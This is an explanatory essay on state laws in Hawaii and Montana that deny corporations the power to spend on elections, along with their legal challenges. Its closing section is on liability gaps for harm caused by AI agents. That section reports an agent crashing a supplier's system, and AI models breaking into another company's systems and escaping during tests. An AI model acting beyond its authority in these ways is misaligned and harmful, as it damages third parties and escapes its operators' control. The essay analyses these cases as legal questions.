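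Hawaii's Act 11 makes any election spending by a corporation ultra vires (beyond its powers) and void. Hawaii otherwise follows the modern rule that a contract stands even if the company lacked the power to make it. Act 11 exempts political spending from that rule, which revives the older doctrine for such spending. A printer who supplied campaign leaflets to a company on credit might be unable to collect payment, much as the sleeping-car firm could not collect its rent from Pullman in 1891. Read literally, the exemption also removes shareholders' right under the statute to ask a court to stop unauthorised political spending, which would leave enforcement to the state.

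Under the Act, the attorney general or the director of commerce and consumer affairs may suspend an organisation's authority to operate, bar it from state contracts, revoke its state tax exemption, label it non-compliant and require extra reports, revoke its charter, or dissolve it. The Act sets no fines and doesn't match penalties to the size of the violation. As written, it could let officials dissolve a company over a $200 donation or impose no penalty at all. Attorney General Anne Lopez, a Democrat whose office would share enforcement duties, was among the bill's critics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* (2026).

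Act 11 also defines "charter privilege" and gives limited liability as its first example. It has no rule that violators lose these privileges. The state could dissolve a company that violates the Act, but the Act does not make shareholders personally liable for the company's debts. Outside the definitions, the term matters only for political committees.

Campaign groups often incorporate so that their organisers are not personally liable for unpaid bills. Act 11 lets political committees keep spending money on elections if they exist only to do so and claim no charter privilege except limited liability. A company can't get around the law by giving money to one of these committees, because supporting a political committee also counts as election activity. The committees will have to raise their money from individuals or other committees.

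### The clause that could void the Act

Act 11 gives foreign corporations no greater rights than Hawaii's own. It covers any foreign corporation that does business or holds property in the state. It also covers a corporation whose only connection to Hawaii is paying for election activity there, such as a Texas company that buys one campaign advertisement in Honolulu, because the payment counts as doing business. In *Bank of Augusta*, Chief Justice Taney had allowed states to set terms for outside companies that came to trade, and Act 11 treats election spending in Hawaii as that kind of trade.

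The entire Act becomes invalid if a final judgment limits the foreign-corporation clause in any respect, even as applied to a single company. This provision is likely meant to protect local businesses, which would otherwise have to stay out of elections while mainland competitors kept spending. But it also means that a challenger could invalidate the whole Act by winning one case about one foreign company, once all appeals had ended, without showing that Hawaii lacks authority over its own corporations.

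A different clause applies if a Hawaii company wins. If striking down part of the Act would restore an organisation's power to spend on elections, the grant of its other powers also becomes invalid. This writes into law Moore's preference for giving corporations no powers rather than political ones. Taken literally, a successful lawsuit by a Hawaii corporation could leave corporations of its kind without statutory power to sign a lease, whereas a successful lawsuit by a Delaware corporation would presumably restore the old law for everyone. The legislature is unlikely to want the first result. The clause works as a threat, meant to make judges reluctant to strike down the restriction.

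### Montana's first version

Montana's campaign started earlier. Jeff Mangan, a former head of the state's campaign-finance regulator, founded the Transparent Election Initiative, which filed a proposed constitutional amendment in August 2025. The draft closely followed Moore's method. It revoked all the powers of every artificial person in Montana and granted back those necessary or convenient for lawful business or charity, but not political spending. Artificial persons included companies, nonprofits, cooperatives and unincorporated associations. The draft expressly preserved each organisation's "legal personhood", so even this version removed one power without attacking corporate personhood itself.

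Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, blocked the proposal, and all seven justices of the Montana Supreme Court agreed with him in *Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen* on 6 January 2026. The state constitution requires a separate vote on each constitutional change, so that voters don't have to accept a change they dislike to get one they want. The organisers argued that every part of their text served one aim. The justices found that it made at least two changes, because it would limit artificial persons to powers found in the constitution and would return some powers but not others. A voter might want to stop corporate election spending without risking a cooperative's other powers. Justice Jim Rice also observed that organisations would have none of the powers they held under existing law until the legislature acted.

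The court ruled only on what a single ballot question can contain, and did not decide whether Montana may deny corporations the power to spend on politics. The proposal failed because it revoked all corporate powers and started again, a step Moore had recommended as protection against courts.

The organisers came back with two simpler proposals that did not begin by revoking every power: an ordinary statute, Initiative 194, and a new constitutional amendment, CI-135. The Montana Supreme Court cleared CI-135 on 24 April, but the amendment needed twice as many signatures as the statute and did not reach the November ballot. Mining, ranching, oil and other business groups asked the same court to stop Initiative 194 as unconstitutional. The justices unanimously declined because, Drew reports, they do not give advisory opinions on a measure that might never become law. Supporters then handed in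 50,000 signatures, according to Ballotpedia, more than the 30,121 they needed.

### What Montana's voters approved

Initiative 194 applies a single set of rules to all artificial persons, whereas Hawaii amended several statutes. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* defines "political spending power" as the legal capacity to pay or contribute anything of value to support or oppose a candidate, party, political committee or ballot question. Under the initiative, Montana does not extend this power to artificial persons, again with an exception for political committees. The initiative covers any election held in Montana, including those for Congress and president. Its news exemption is broader than Hawaii's because genuine news and commentary need not come from a broadcaster or periodical to qualify.

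The biggest difference is the penalty. An organisation that spends on politics forfeits all its charter privileges "as a matter of law", and the initiative lists limited liability first among them. To regain them, the organisation must give up the full amount it spent, even if its side lost the election, certify that it will comply in future, and meet any other conditions the state sets.

Mary Inc., the vet's one-person company, owed $300,000 and had $80,000, so its creditors lost $220,000 and Mary kept her house. If it were a Montana company and had bought a $500 advertisement for a candidate, it could forfeit limited liability, and the creditors might pursue Mary for the $220,000. In companies with several shareholders, those who had no say in the spending could face the same risk as those who ordered it. The initiative doesn't specify whether owners would be liable for debts from before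 the violation, or exactly when they would lose protection. It leaves the procedure to the secretary of state, who must provide notice and a hearing.

Forfeiture applies only to privileges that come from Montana law. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation get their limited liability from Delaware law, so they would keep it. A small Montana firm could expose its owners to its debts by buying one advertisement, while a national corporation chartered in Delaware could spend a thousand times as much without putting its shareholders' assets at risk. The summary printed on the ballot described the penalty more broadly, as forfeiting "all privileges to do business in Montana". If courts adopt that reading, a company chartered elsewhere could lose its permission to operate in the state. Losing that permission would matter a great deal to a mining company but very little to an out-of-state group that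 only buys advertisements.

Montana's law also lacks Hawaii's self-destruct clause. If a court strikes down one part, the valid parts remain in force, and the withdrawn power does not return by implication. A judgment in favour of foreign corporations could therefore leave Montana's own companies restricted, an outcome Hawaii's legislators sought to avoid.

Montana voters passed the Montana Plan on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34%, with 97% of the vote counted (Mabie 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). Its prominent supporters included Marc Racicot, a former Republican governor, and Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator. Unless a court intervenes, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before Hawaii's. Opponents sued on election night. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing 2026) lists two federal lawsuits against Hawaii's law already filed by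 then.

### Bills and ballot plans in other states

Elsewhere the plan has mostly failed in legislatures. By May 2026, lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced versions of it, but only Hawaii had advanced one, Bloomberg Government found. Hawaii's legislators agreed on a compromise after weeks of negotiation. The states that had not advanced their bills included California and New York. In about a dozen more states, supporters had only draft bills or early plans for a ballot campaign.

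Business associations oppose the plan, and so do many labour unions, because a law that covers nonprofits and unincorporated associations can stop a union's political spending as well as an employer's. Moore told Bloomberg Government that Montana was the main target because a ballot initiative does not need the approval of unions, the Chamber of Commerce or party leaders. The results so far support his reasoning, but only some states let citizens propose laws by ballot initiative.

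Honest Elections Oregon wants to put a state constitutional amendment on the 2028 ballot that would bar corporations, nonprofits and other business entities from spending on political races (VanderHart 2026, *Oregon ballot initiative would skirt Citizens United, ban corporate money from elections*). Oregon's first limits on political donations in three decades begin in January 2027, but they do not apply to independent expenditures. Under those limits, a union or company could still buy its own advertisements for a candidate, which the amendment would prohibit.

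A director of the Service Employees International Union in Oregon, which helped negotiate the new donation limits, objected that the group behind the measure was not interested in a system that works. The state's largest business lobby suggested it would also oppose the measure. Even sceptics who considered the idea illegal thought it could pass.

### What the approach leaves in place

Move to Amend supports the Montana plan and hopes other states will copy it, but warns supporters not to oversell it. Moore's paper says the plan will make *Citizens United* irrelevant, while Move to Amend says it will not, even if all fifty states adopt it.

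These measures restrict organisations, not individuals. A billionaire can still pay for independent advertisements or give millions to a political committee, and might give more to replace what companies no longer spend. Moore accepts that wealthy donors will keep spending, but told Bloomberg Government that the plan would at least stop them from hiding behind shell companies.

It is uncertain how much money these measures would remove from politics. Moore's paper reports that independent spending by outside groups in U.S. elections grew from $144 million in 2008 to $4.21 billion in 2024. That total includes committees funded by rich individuals, who could continue as before, so it is not a measure of corporate spending. The effect on secrecy may be easier to predict. In 2024 Future Forward, a committee supporting Democratic candidates, reported receiving $205 million from an affiliated nonprofit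 that did not have to name its donors. Where a law like Montana's applied, the nonprofit could not make that payment, and the donors would have to give directly to a committee that reports its contributors.

Move to Amend also objects that the plan deals only with political spending. A corporation in Montana or Hawaii can still invoke equal protection, due process and the protection against unreasonable searches, because those rights apply to things it still has the power to do, such as owning property and keeping records. A state could hardly limit those rights by the same method without taking away the powers that make a corporation useful. Move to Amend therefore treats the state laws as a step toward its federal amendment, which would abolish corporate constitutional rights, and urges its supporters to campaign for both.

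## Whether a state can withhold a power that the First Amendment protects

Hawaii and Montana are relying on an argument that no court has yet accepted or rejected. Moore sets it out at length in his 2025 paper, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A corporation has only the powers that its state grants it.
2. A state may amend or withdraw those powers.
3. *Citizens United* limits how government may regulate a corporation's right to spend on elections. It does not oblige a state to give a corporation the power to do so.
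4. A state may therefore decline to grant that power.

All three premises are at least partly right. Most of the disagreement is about what they leave out and whether the conclusion follows.

### Where a corporation's powers come from

Courts since *Dartmouth College* have repeated that a corporation has only the powers its charter or statute gives it. Moore adds a line from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United*, that a corporation of 1791, like one today, was confined to the objectives in its charter. But in the other half of that sentence, Scalia said the dissenting justices had no evidence that corporations' "speech in the pursuit of those objectives could be censored". On his view, a state's power to limit a company to running a canal did not imply a power to control what the company said about canals.

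Moore's comparison with flying has a similar weakness. No change in the law would enable people to fly, but a company with a bank account can buy an advertisement even if its charter doesn't give it that power. Only the threat of a penalty stops it. A child who signs a contract is a better comparison. The contract doesn't bind the child, and nobody considers that a punishment for signing. If Hawaii had only made political payments void, its law would resemble that rule. But Hawaii also lets officials suspend or dissolve the company, which makes the law look much more like a ban.

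Moore accepts in his paper that *Citizens United* protected the people who had gathered in a corporation, not the corporation for its own sake. He means this as a limit on the ruling, but it helps his opponents because, by his own account, human beings do not get their power to speak from the state. The law firm Holtzman Vogel argues in *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United; Legal Challenges Expected* that a corporation's statutory powers can't be separated from its members' First Amendment rights. Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, gave legislators much the same warning before they passed the bill.

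Defenders of the limit can answer that the corporation's members lose nothing, because each may still speak and spend as an individual.

### Taking powers back

Moore cites Supreme Court decisions of 1882 and 1892 to show that a state may withdraw powers it has already granted. The decisions let legislatures change or revoke charters without giving a reason, regardless of motive. They are good authority against a company that calls its charter a contract, but weaker authority about speech, because the Court did not begin to apply the First Amendment's speech clause to the states until 1925.

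A state's motive must matter sometimes. If a legislature used its reserved power to revoke the charters of all companies with Catholic owners, or of all companies that had criticised the governor, no modern court would accept that the state needs no reason for what it does to its own creations. The plan's defenders presumably agree, so they have to argue that keeping corporate money out of elections is a permissible reason. That is a First Amendment argument, which the plan was meant to avoid.

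### What the Supreme Court decided in 1978, 2010 and 2012

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on most referendum campaigns. Two national banks and three companies had wanted to oppose a state constitutional amendment allowing a graduated income tax. Writing for the majority, Justice Lewis Powell considered whether the state had restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, rather than whether a corporation has the same rights as a human being. He reasoned that speech about a referendum is just as useful to voters when it comes from a corporation.

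Powell thought it made little difference that state law had created some of the speakers. The dissenters gave this more weight. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, thought that a state need not let its own creation consume it, a phrase that Moore's paper adapts. Justice William Rehnquist came closer to Moore's argument. He reasoned that a corporation has the rights that go with the purposes for which the state formed or admitted it, and that for a commercial company, those rights do not include political expression. Moore is right that the Court has never ruled on a law written like Hawaii's, but Rehnquist proposed something very similar almost fifty years ago, and no other justice joined him.

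*Bellotti* concerned ballot questions, and the Court left open in a footnote whether corporate spending on candidates might be corrupting enough to restrict. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court allowed Michigan to restrict such spending. One of its reasons was that state-granted advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life help corporations build wealth.

*Citizens United* overruled *Austin*. A nonprofit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then running for president, and wanted to pay to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law prohibited corporations and unions from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds. Five of the nine justices held the prohibition unconstitutional because, in their view, independent spending does not corrupt candidates or create the appearance of corruption.

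The majority rejected the argument from state-granted advantages, quoting Scalia's dissent in *Austin* that it is "rudimentary" that a state cannot demand the forfeiture of First Amendment rights "as the price of those special advantages". It also rejected the government's point that a corporation could set up a political action committee, a separate fund that raises voluntary donations from shareholders and employees. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that such a committee was a different association from the corporation, so its speech was not the corporation's.

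The ruling left in place the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates. A state can therefore use an ordinary statute to forbid the online shop's company from giving a candidate $1,000, without relying on a theory about corporate powers. States need Moore's argument only to restrict independent spending and spending on ballot questions.

Montana had tried an ordinary ban on independent spending, and lost in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012). The Court voted 5–4 to reverse the state court's decision without hearing oral argument, writing that there could be "no serious doubt" that *Citizens United* applied. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii's innovative solution*, published this year, presents a watchdog group's brief in support of Act 11. The group argues that the safeguards the Court expected to check corporate spending have failed. That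 may well be true, but the Court was unwilling to reconsider its assumptions when Montana offered evidence against them in 2012, and a trial judge has no authority to do so.

Moore's reading of these cases is literally correct. Massachusetts, Congress and Montana had each forbidden corporations to use a power the corporations had, while Hawaii and Montana now say that corporations lack that power. But Montana's 1912 law and its 2026 law would both stop the same company from buying the same advertisement. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) argues that the new kind of law simply reclassifies speech as a power that the state can revoke.

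### Benefits that come with conditions

Under the *unconstitutional conditions* doctrine, a state may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. The difference in wording might still matter if a state could attach any terms it liked to such a benefit.

*Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) is a standard example. Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas public college on one-year contracts, and the college did not renew his contract after he publicly criticised its governing board. He had no formal right to another year. The college could have let him go for many reasons or for none, but the Supreme Court held that it could not do so to punish him for what he had said. Applied to corporations, the doctrine suggests that a state may decline to offer limited liability at all, but may not offer it only to groups that keep quiet about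 elections.

One of Moore's two replies is that a state which leaves political spending out of a corporation's powers takes no right away, because it defines the corporation before anyone has acquired a right. This argument is stronger for companies formed after the law takes effect than for existing ones. Moore says that existing companies accepted their charters subject to later changes, but their agreement is a poor defence, because everyone who takes a benefit on an unconstitutional condition has in some sense agreed to the condition.

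His other, stronger reply draws on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the federal government forbid abortion counselling in family-planning projects that it paid for. Clinics could still offer that counselling separately with other money, so the condition applied only to the project. Moore argues that people who form a corporation are in the same position, because they remain free to spend on politics outside it.

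*Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), an older and unanimous decision, may help him more. Under federal tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity, but the charity may do only a little lobbying. The Court upheld this limit, noting that a charity could lobby through a separate affiliate that did not receive deductible gifts. Hawaii's Act 11 likewise lets people pool their own money in a political committee, which may have limited liability. The Act's defenders can argue that the state has set aside one kind of organisation for politics and others for everything else.

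Whether these cases fit depends on who receives the benefit. If the shareholders do, *Rust* favours the state, because they have plenty of room to speak outside the corporation. If the corporation does, it has no such room, because everything it owns and does goes through the corporate form, so a limit on the form silences it completely on elections. *Citizens United* supports the second answer, since it treated the corporation as an association with its own right to speak and did not accept a separate committee as a substitute. Hawaii leaves corporations a narrower alternative than the one the Court rejected there, because a Hawaii company may not even support a committee with its own money.

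In their best case, the defenders are therefore asking the Court to draw a line it has not drawn before. They can point out that the First Amendment does not require states to have corporation laws at all. If it still required every corporation to have political powers, federal judges would in effect be writing part of each state's corporation law. Moore calls this a "natural law of corporations", and it would be hard to reconcile with two centuries of cases that leave the subject to the states. But the challengers need only the narrower rule the Court has already stated, that a state which offers the corporate form may not require corporations to give up political speech in exchange. On existing precedent, the challengers have the better argument.

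### Companies from elsewhere and federal elections

A state's authority as creator covers only the corporations it creates. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), Act 11 also silences organisations formed outside Hawaii, including the Chamber. To restrict those organisations, Hawaii has to rely on the older rule that a state may exclude foreign corporations or set terms for admitting them.

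That rule has narrowed since Taney's day. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Company* (1922), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not cancel a Missouri company's licence for using the federal courts, which the company had a constitutional right to do. *NAACP v. Alabama* (1964) is closer still to the First Amendment question. Alabama had shut out the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a nonprofit incorporated in New York, partly for failing to register as a foreign corporation. The Court ordered the state to let it back in, writing that the case was really about "the freedom of individuals to associate for the collective advocacy of ideas" rather than a corporation's privilege of doing business.

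Hawaii can fairly reply that Alabama wanted to suppress one organisation because of its views, while Act 11 applies to all sides. This makes Act 11 far less objectionable, but the law struck down in *Citizens United* also applied to all sides. A company whose only contact with Hawaii is an advertisement perhaps has the easiest claim, since it wants nothing from the state except to be heard there. A final victory for such a company would also have the widest effect, because it would void all of Act 11.

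Montana's initiative has an extra problem because it covers elections for Congress and president. Federal campaign-finance law overrides state laws "with respect to election to Federal office", and it leaves corporations free to spend independently on those elections. Moore would answer that the initiative is corporation law, and that federal law rarely gives corporations powers. He has some support from *Stern v. General Electric* (1991), in which a federal appeals court let a shareholder use New York corporation law to challenge his company's spending on its political committee, even though federal law regulates such committees. But New York's rules against wasting company money applied to all spending, while Montana's law is only about elections, so a court could easily find that federal law displaces it for federal races. The rest of the initiative would survive that ruling.

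### Newspapers, vague terms and nonprofits

Both laws exempt news and commentary. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii's *Act 11*, a web page about the first Hawaii lawsuit, accuses the state of choosing which speakers have First Amendment rights. *Citizens United* supports this objection, because the majority said that media corporations have no greater right to speak than other corporations.

Removing the exemption would weaken the states' position, because most newspapers belong to corporations and could no longer publish an endorsement. Newspapers are also a problem for the argument that a right means nothing without a power. If that were so, a state could decline to give newspaper companies the power to criticise officials, and no one could object. Defenders of the argument could reply that freedom of the press would prevent this. But then a constitutional right does limit which powers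 a state may withhold, and they would need to explain why freedom of speech does not.

The vagueness complaint is more ordinary. Act 11 covers spending that "directly or indirectly" supports or opposes a candidate. The Grassroot Institute, which promotes limited government, might publish a report in October criticising the housing record of a mayor up for re-election. The institute says it can't tell whether such a report would count as election activity, and the possible penalty is dissolution. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court found the words "support" and "oppose" clear enough in a federal rule for political parties. But parties exist to win elections, so they have less reason to wonder whether their spending counts. Hawaii's courts could fix much of this problem by reading the Act more narrowly, perhaps limiting it to messages that ask for a vote, but that would not answer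 the main First Amendment claim.

Nonprofits have a stronger claim to an exemption than most businesses do. Many restrictions arose from the fear that a company would turn money earned from customers into political influence unrelated to public support for its views. That fear applies less to a group that people fund because of its views. Even when the Supreme Court still allowed bans on corporate political spending, it exempted some such groups in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). A columnist in Aloha State Daily's *Pipikaula Corner* (2026) predicts that Act 11 will mostly hurt small local organisations.

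The states had a practical reason to include nonprofits, even though a law covering only business corporations would be easier to defend. Much of the election money from undisclosed donors passes through nonprofits, and a company could evade a law that exempted them by giving to a friendly nonprofit.

### The lawsuits in Hawaii

The Grassroot Institute sued on 5 June 2026, three weeks after the governor signed Act 11. Its lawyers come from the Institute for Free Speech, a Washington group that litigates against campaign-finance restrictions. Grassroot claims that the act violates the freedoms of speech, association, press, petition and assembly, and that it is unconstitutionally vague. It wants the court to declare the law invalid and block its enforcement.

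The institute says that the Act would stop it from opposing, for instance, a constitutional amendment to create a statewide property tax. This is very close to what the banks in *Bellotti* wanted to do. This claim may be the hardest for the state to answer, because a ballot question has no candidate for the spending to corrupt.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed the second suit on 24 September. Judge Leslie Kobayashi is hearing both cases, Wing reports. On 13 October she heard argument on the institute's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the Act while the case continues, and on the state's motion to dismiss. She then cancelled a November hearing in the Chamber's case because she could decide on the written arguments. She also refused to accept a brief supporting the law from Senator Karl Rhoads, its sponsor, and other lawmakers and legal experts. By early December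 she did not appear to have ruled on either request for an injunction. Her decision should show how she views the main argument, since a court grants such an injunction only to a party that is likely to win.

The cases have divided people who usually agree about civil liberties. The national American Civil Liberties Union sided with the challengers, and Silvert (2026) announced in *The ACLU Didn’t Need To Join This Fight* that he was giving up his membership because of it.

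Lopez had told legislators that the bill "is likely impossible to defend", a remark that the Grassroot Institute now quotes against the state. Her office has defended the law anyway, but her term ends on 7 December and Governor Green decided not to reappoint her. Wing expected him to nominate her deputy, Matthew Dvonch, who would need the state senate's approval. The law's supporters are now asking the question in the title of a newspaper column, *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (Fukumoto, 2026).

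### Montana's law without its attorney general

The Frontier Institute, three other Montana advocacy groups and the state Republican Party sued in federal court on election day, Mabie reports. In *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, they argue that Initiative 194 is "a ban on an organization's speech". They also argue that it violates the freedoms of speech, press, assembly, petition and association, and that it is too vague to follow.

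*Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* (Winger, 2026) points out that the party is not a corporation, which makes its position unusual. The party claims an injury because corporations contribute to the account it uses for independent spending, and those contributions would stop. The case is before Judge William Mercer, whom President Trump appointed.

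Attorney General Austin Knudsen, the lead defendant, agrees with the challengers that the initiative infringes free speech. He announced on 16 November that he would not defend it (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). Within days the initiative's sponsors, the Transparent Election Initiative, asked the court to let them defend it instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*). By early December the court does not seem to have ruled on that request or on the law, which is due to take effect on 1 January.

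If the judge admits the sponsors, he will hear the argument from people who believe it, but they may find it harder to appeal. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of California's ban on same-sex marriage had defended it at trial after state officials refused to. When they lost, the Supreme Court held that they could not appeal because they had no more personal stake in the law than any other citizen. Montana's sponsors could face the same obstacle unless a state official appeals or Montana law authorises them to act for the state. The challengers could easily appeal if they lost.

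Moore told Mabie that he could imagine the Montana case reaching the Supreme Court after months or years. If Montana's officials decline to appeal a loss, Hawaii's cases would be more likely to get there, provided that Hawaii's next attorney general keeps defending the law.

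## Where liability fails when an AI agent causes harm

The online shop's AI agent checked a wholesaler's prices so often that the wholesaler's ordering system failed, and the wholesaler lost $10 million. To recover the money, the wholesaler needs both a legal rule that makes some person or company responsible and a defendant who can pay. If either is missing, there is a *liability gap*. The size of this gap matters especially in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say American law may not cover agents that go rogue.

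### Why a program is not an employee

The rule that makes an employer pay for its employees' wrongs does not automatically extend to software, though it would be the wholesaler's easiest route. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

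The law therefore treats the shop's AI agent more like a delivery van than like the van's driver. If the driver carelessly hits a wall, the shop pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well. If the van hits the wall because its brakes fail, the wall's owner generally has to show that somebody neglected the brakes or that the manufacturer sold a defective van.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had done this, in a passage quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

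Judges made the rule that holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs, so they could extend it to programs. They would have to decide what counts as wrongful conduct by a program, perhaps by asking whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. A clerk who sent a stranger's website many thousands of requests a minute would probably have been careless. But the wholesaler would still recover very little if the shop belonged to a company with almost no money. If the owner had never set up a company, he would owe the whole sum personally.

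### Finding a careless human

Without that rule, the wholesaler has to prove negligence. It must show that some person or company failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The harmed party could argue that both the owner and the firm that built the agent were careless. The owner let the agent rent computing power without a cap and checked the accounts only once a month. The firm could have limited how often the agent contacted any one website. Such limits are easy to add and common in software that collects data from the web, so a court might expect them. But the owner is a shopkeeper who bought a product and may never have heard of a request limit.

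Foreseeability is harder to prove when an AI system acts on its own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a system's autonomy protects the people around it from liability. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and can deny knowing about the copying or being able to supervise it. The developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents themselves.

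This makes the user's position sound safer than it is, since someone who can turn a system off has at least some ability to supervise it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also point out that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unguarded with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an unforeseeable explosion. The House of Lords still ruled for the boy, because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable.

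Blycha and colleagues conclude that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and not a defence. They have an interest in that conclusion because they promote a registry that would tie each agent to a responsible person, but the legal point is sound. Foreseeability still depends a lot on how broadly a court describes the harm. The shop's owner could have considered and guarded against the risk that an agent might overload somebody's website. But if the court described the risk only as "an agent might do something harmful", that would be foreseeable of almost any agent, and the test would be nearly meaningless. The wholesaler would still have to name a precaution that a careful person would have taken.

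Publicity about earlier incidents helps claimants. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not. A developer that tests hacking agents now has ample warning that they may escape. A shopkeeper who uses an agent to check prices has less warning, because a break-in by an experimental model is weak evidence of the risks of that task.

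Another obstacle is that American courts generally do not make careless people pay strangers for purely financial losses. The wholesaler would have to argue that the crash damaged its property or that an exception applied. The employer of a careless human clerk could raise the same defence.

The wholesaler might do better with an old property claim called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable belongings. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California used it to stop a company whose software was searching eBay's auction listings about 100,000 times a day. At 5,000 requests a minute, the shop's agent would reach that number in twenty minutes. The wholesaler would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to prove that somebody intended the contact. People at Bidder's Edge had decided to search eBay, and eBay had objected, whereas the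 shop's owner never decided to contact the wholesaler. The wholesaler could reply that an owner who sends out a program to beat everyone's prices intends it to visit other sellers' websites. If a court accepted that, the program's status as a mere instrument would help the wholesaler, because the program's requests would count as the shop's own.

### Who is bound by the agent's contracts

Contract law works much better for AI agents. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, a program can form a contract for the person who uses it even if no human looked at the terms. Suppose the shop's agent orders 4,000 mugs at $12 each. The shop owes the supplier $48,000, even if the agent never told the owner about the order.

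Roman law had a comparable problem with slaves, who were not legal persons but often ran businesses. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it. If the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside, creditors could claim only up to the value of the fund. A shop owner who gives an AI agent $50,000 does not get such a limit without setting up a company.

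The law is less settled when a contract depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led one firm's software to sell a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of the programmer who had written the software. Since he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, the exchange was wrong to cancel. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. When an AI agent decides for itself to accept an absurdly low quote from a confused supplier, there may be no programmer whose knowledge is relevant.

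None of this helps the wholesaler unless it has a contract with the shop. It might have one without realising it, because many websites make visitors accept terms before showing prices, and those terms often ban automated requests. If the agent clicked "I accept", the wholesaler could sue for breach of contract, which usually requires no proof of carelessness. But the claim would be against whoever is bound by the terms, and if that is the shop's company, the wholesaler again has a good claim against a defendant with almost no money.

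### Crimes without intent

Liability is hardest to establish in criminal law. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but usually only if it is intentional. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required state of mind. Hattie expects this to be very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

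The 1909 *New York Central* decision allowed a court to treat an employee's guilty purpose as the railroad's. In that case, the traffic managers who agreed to the illegal sugar refunds had such a purpose. When an AI agent causes harm and no human had a guilty purpose, a court has none to attribute to the company under that rule.

Calo told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as going ahead despite being "substantially certain the crime would occur". Many American criminal codes define recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. By that definition, a developer that saw its agents escape several times and kept running the same test might be at more risk of conviction than Calo suggests. But the prosecutor would first have to find a crime for which recklessness is enough.

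### Blame and payment

Writers on AI often call all these problems a "responsibility gap". The phrase comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, whose 2004 article of that name dealt with machines that learn. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. A learning machine changes its rules in use, so its maker does not fix them in advance. Matthias concluded that the maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

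This has some force as a claim about blame. The shop's owner didn't choose to harm the wholesaler and would probably have been horrified to find out. One objection is that people can be to blame for releasing something they know they cannot predict, as someone would be for letting a tiger loose without knowing whom it would bite. That may justify blaming the owner for taking a risk, though perhaps not for the whole $10 million.

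Matthias meant his conclusion to cover legal liability as well as moral responsibility, but it does not follow for legal liability. The law regularly makes people pay for harm they could neither predict nor control. A careful employer is liable for the harm an employee causes by driving recklessly on the job, even though nobody thinks the employer did anything wrong. A legislature could likewise make the shop's owner pay without deciding whether the owner deserved to.

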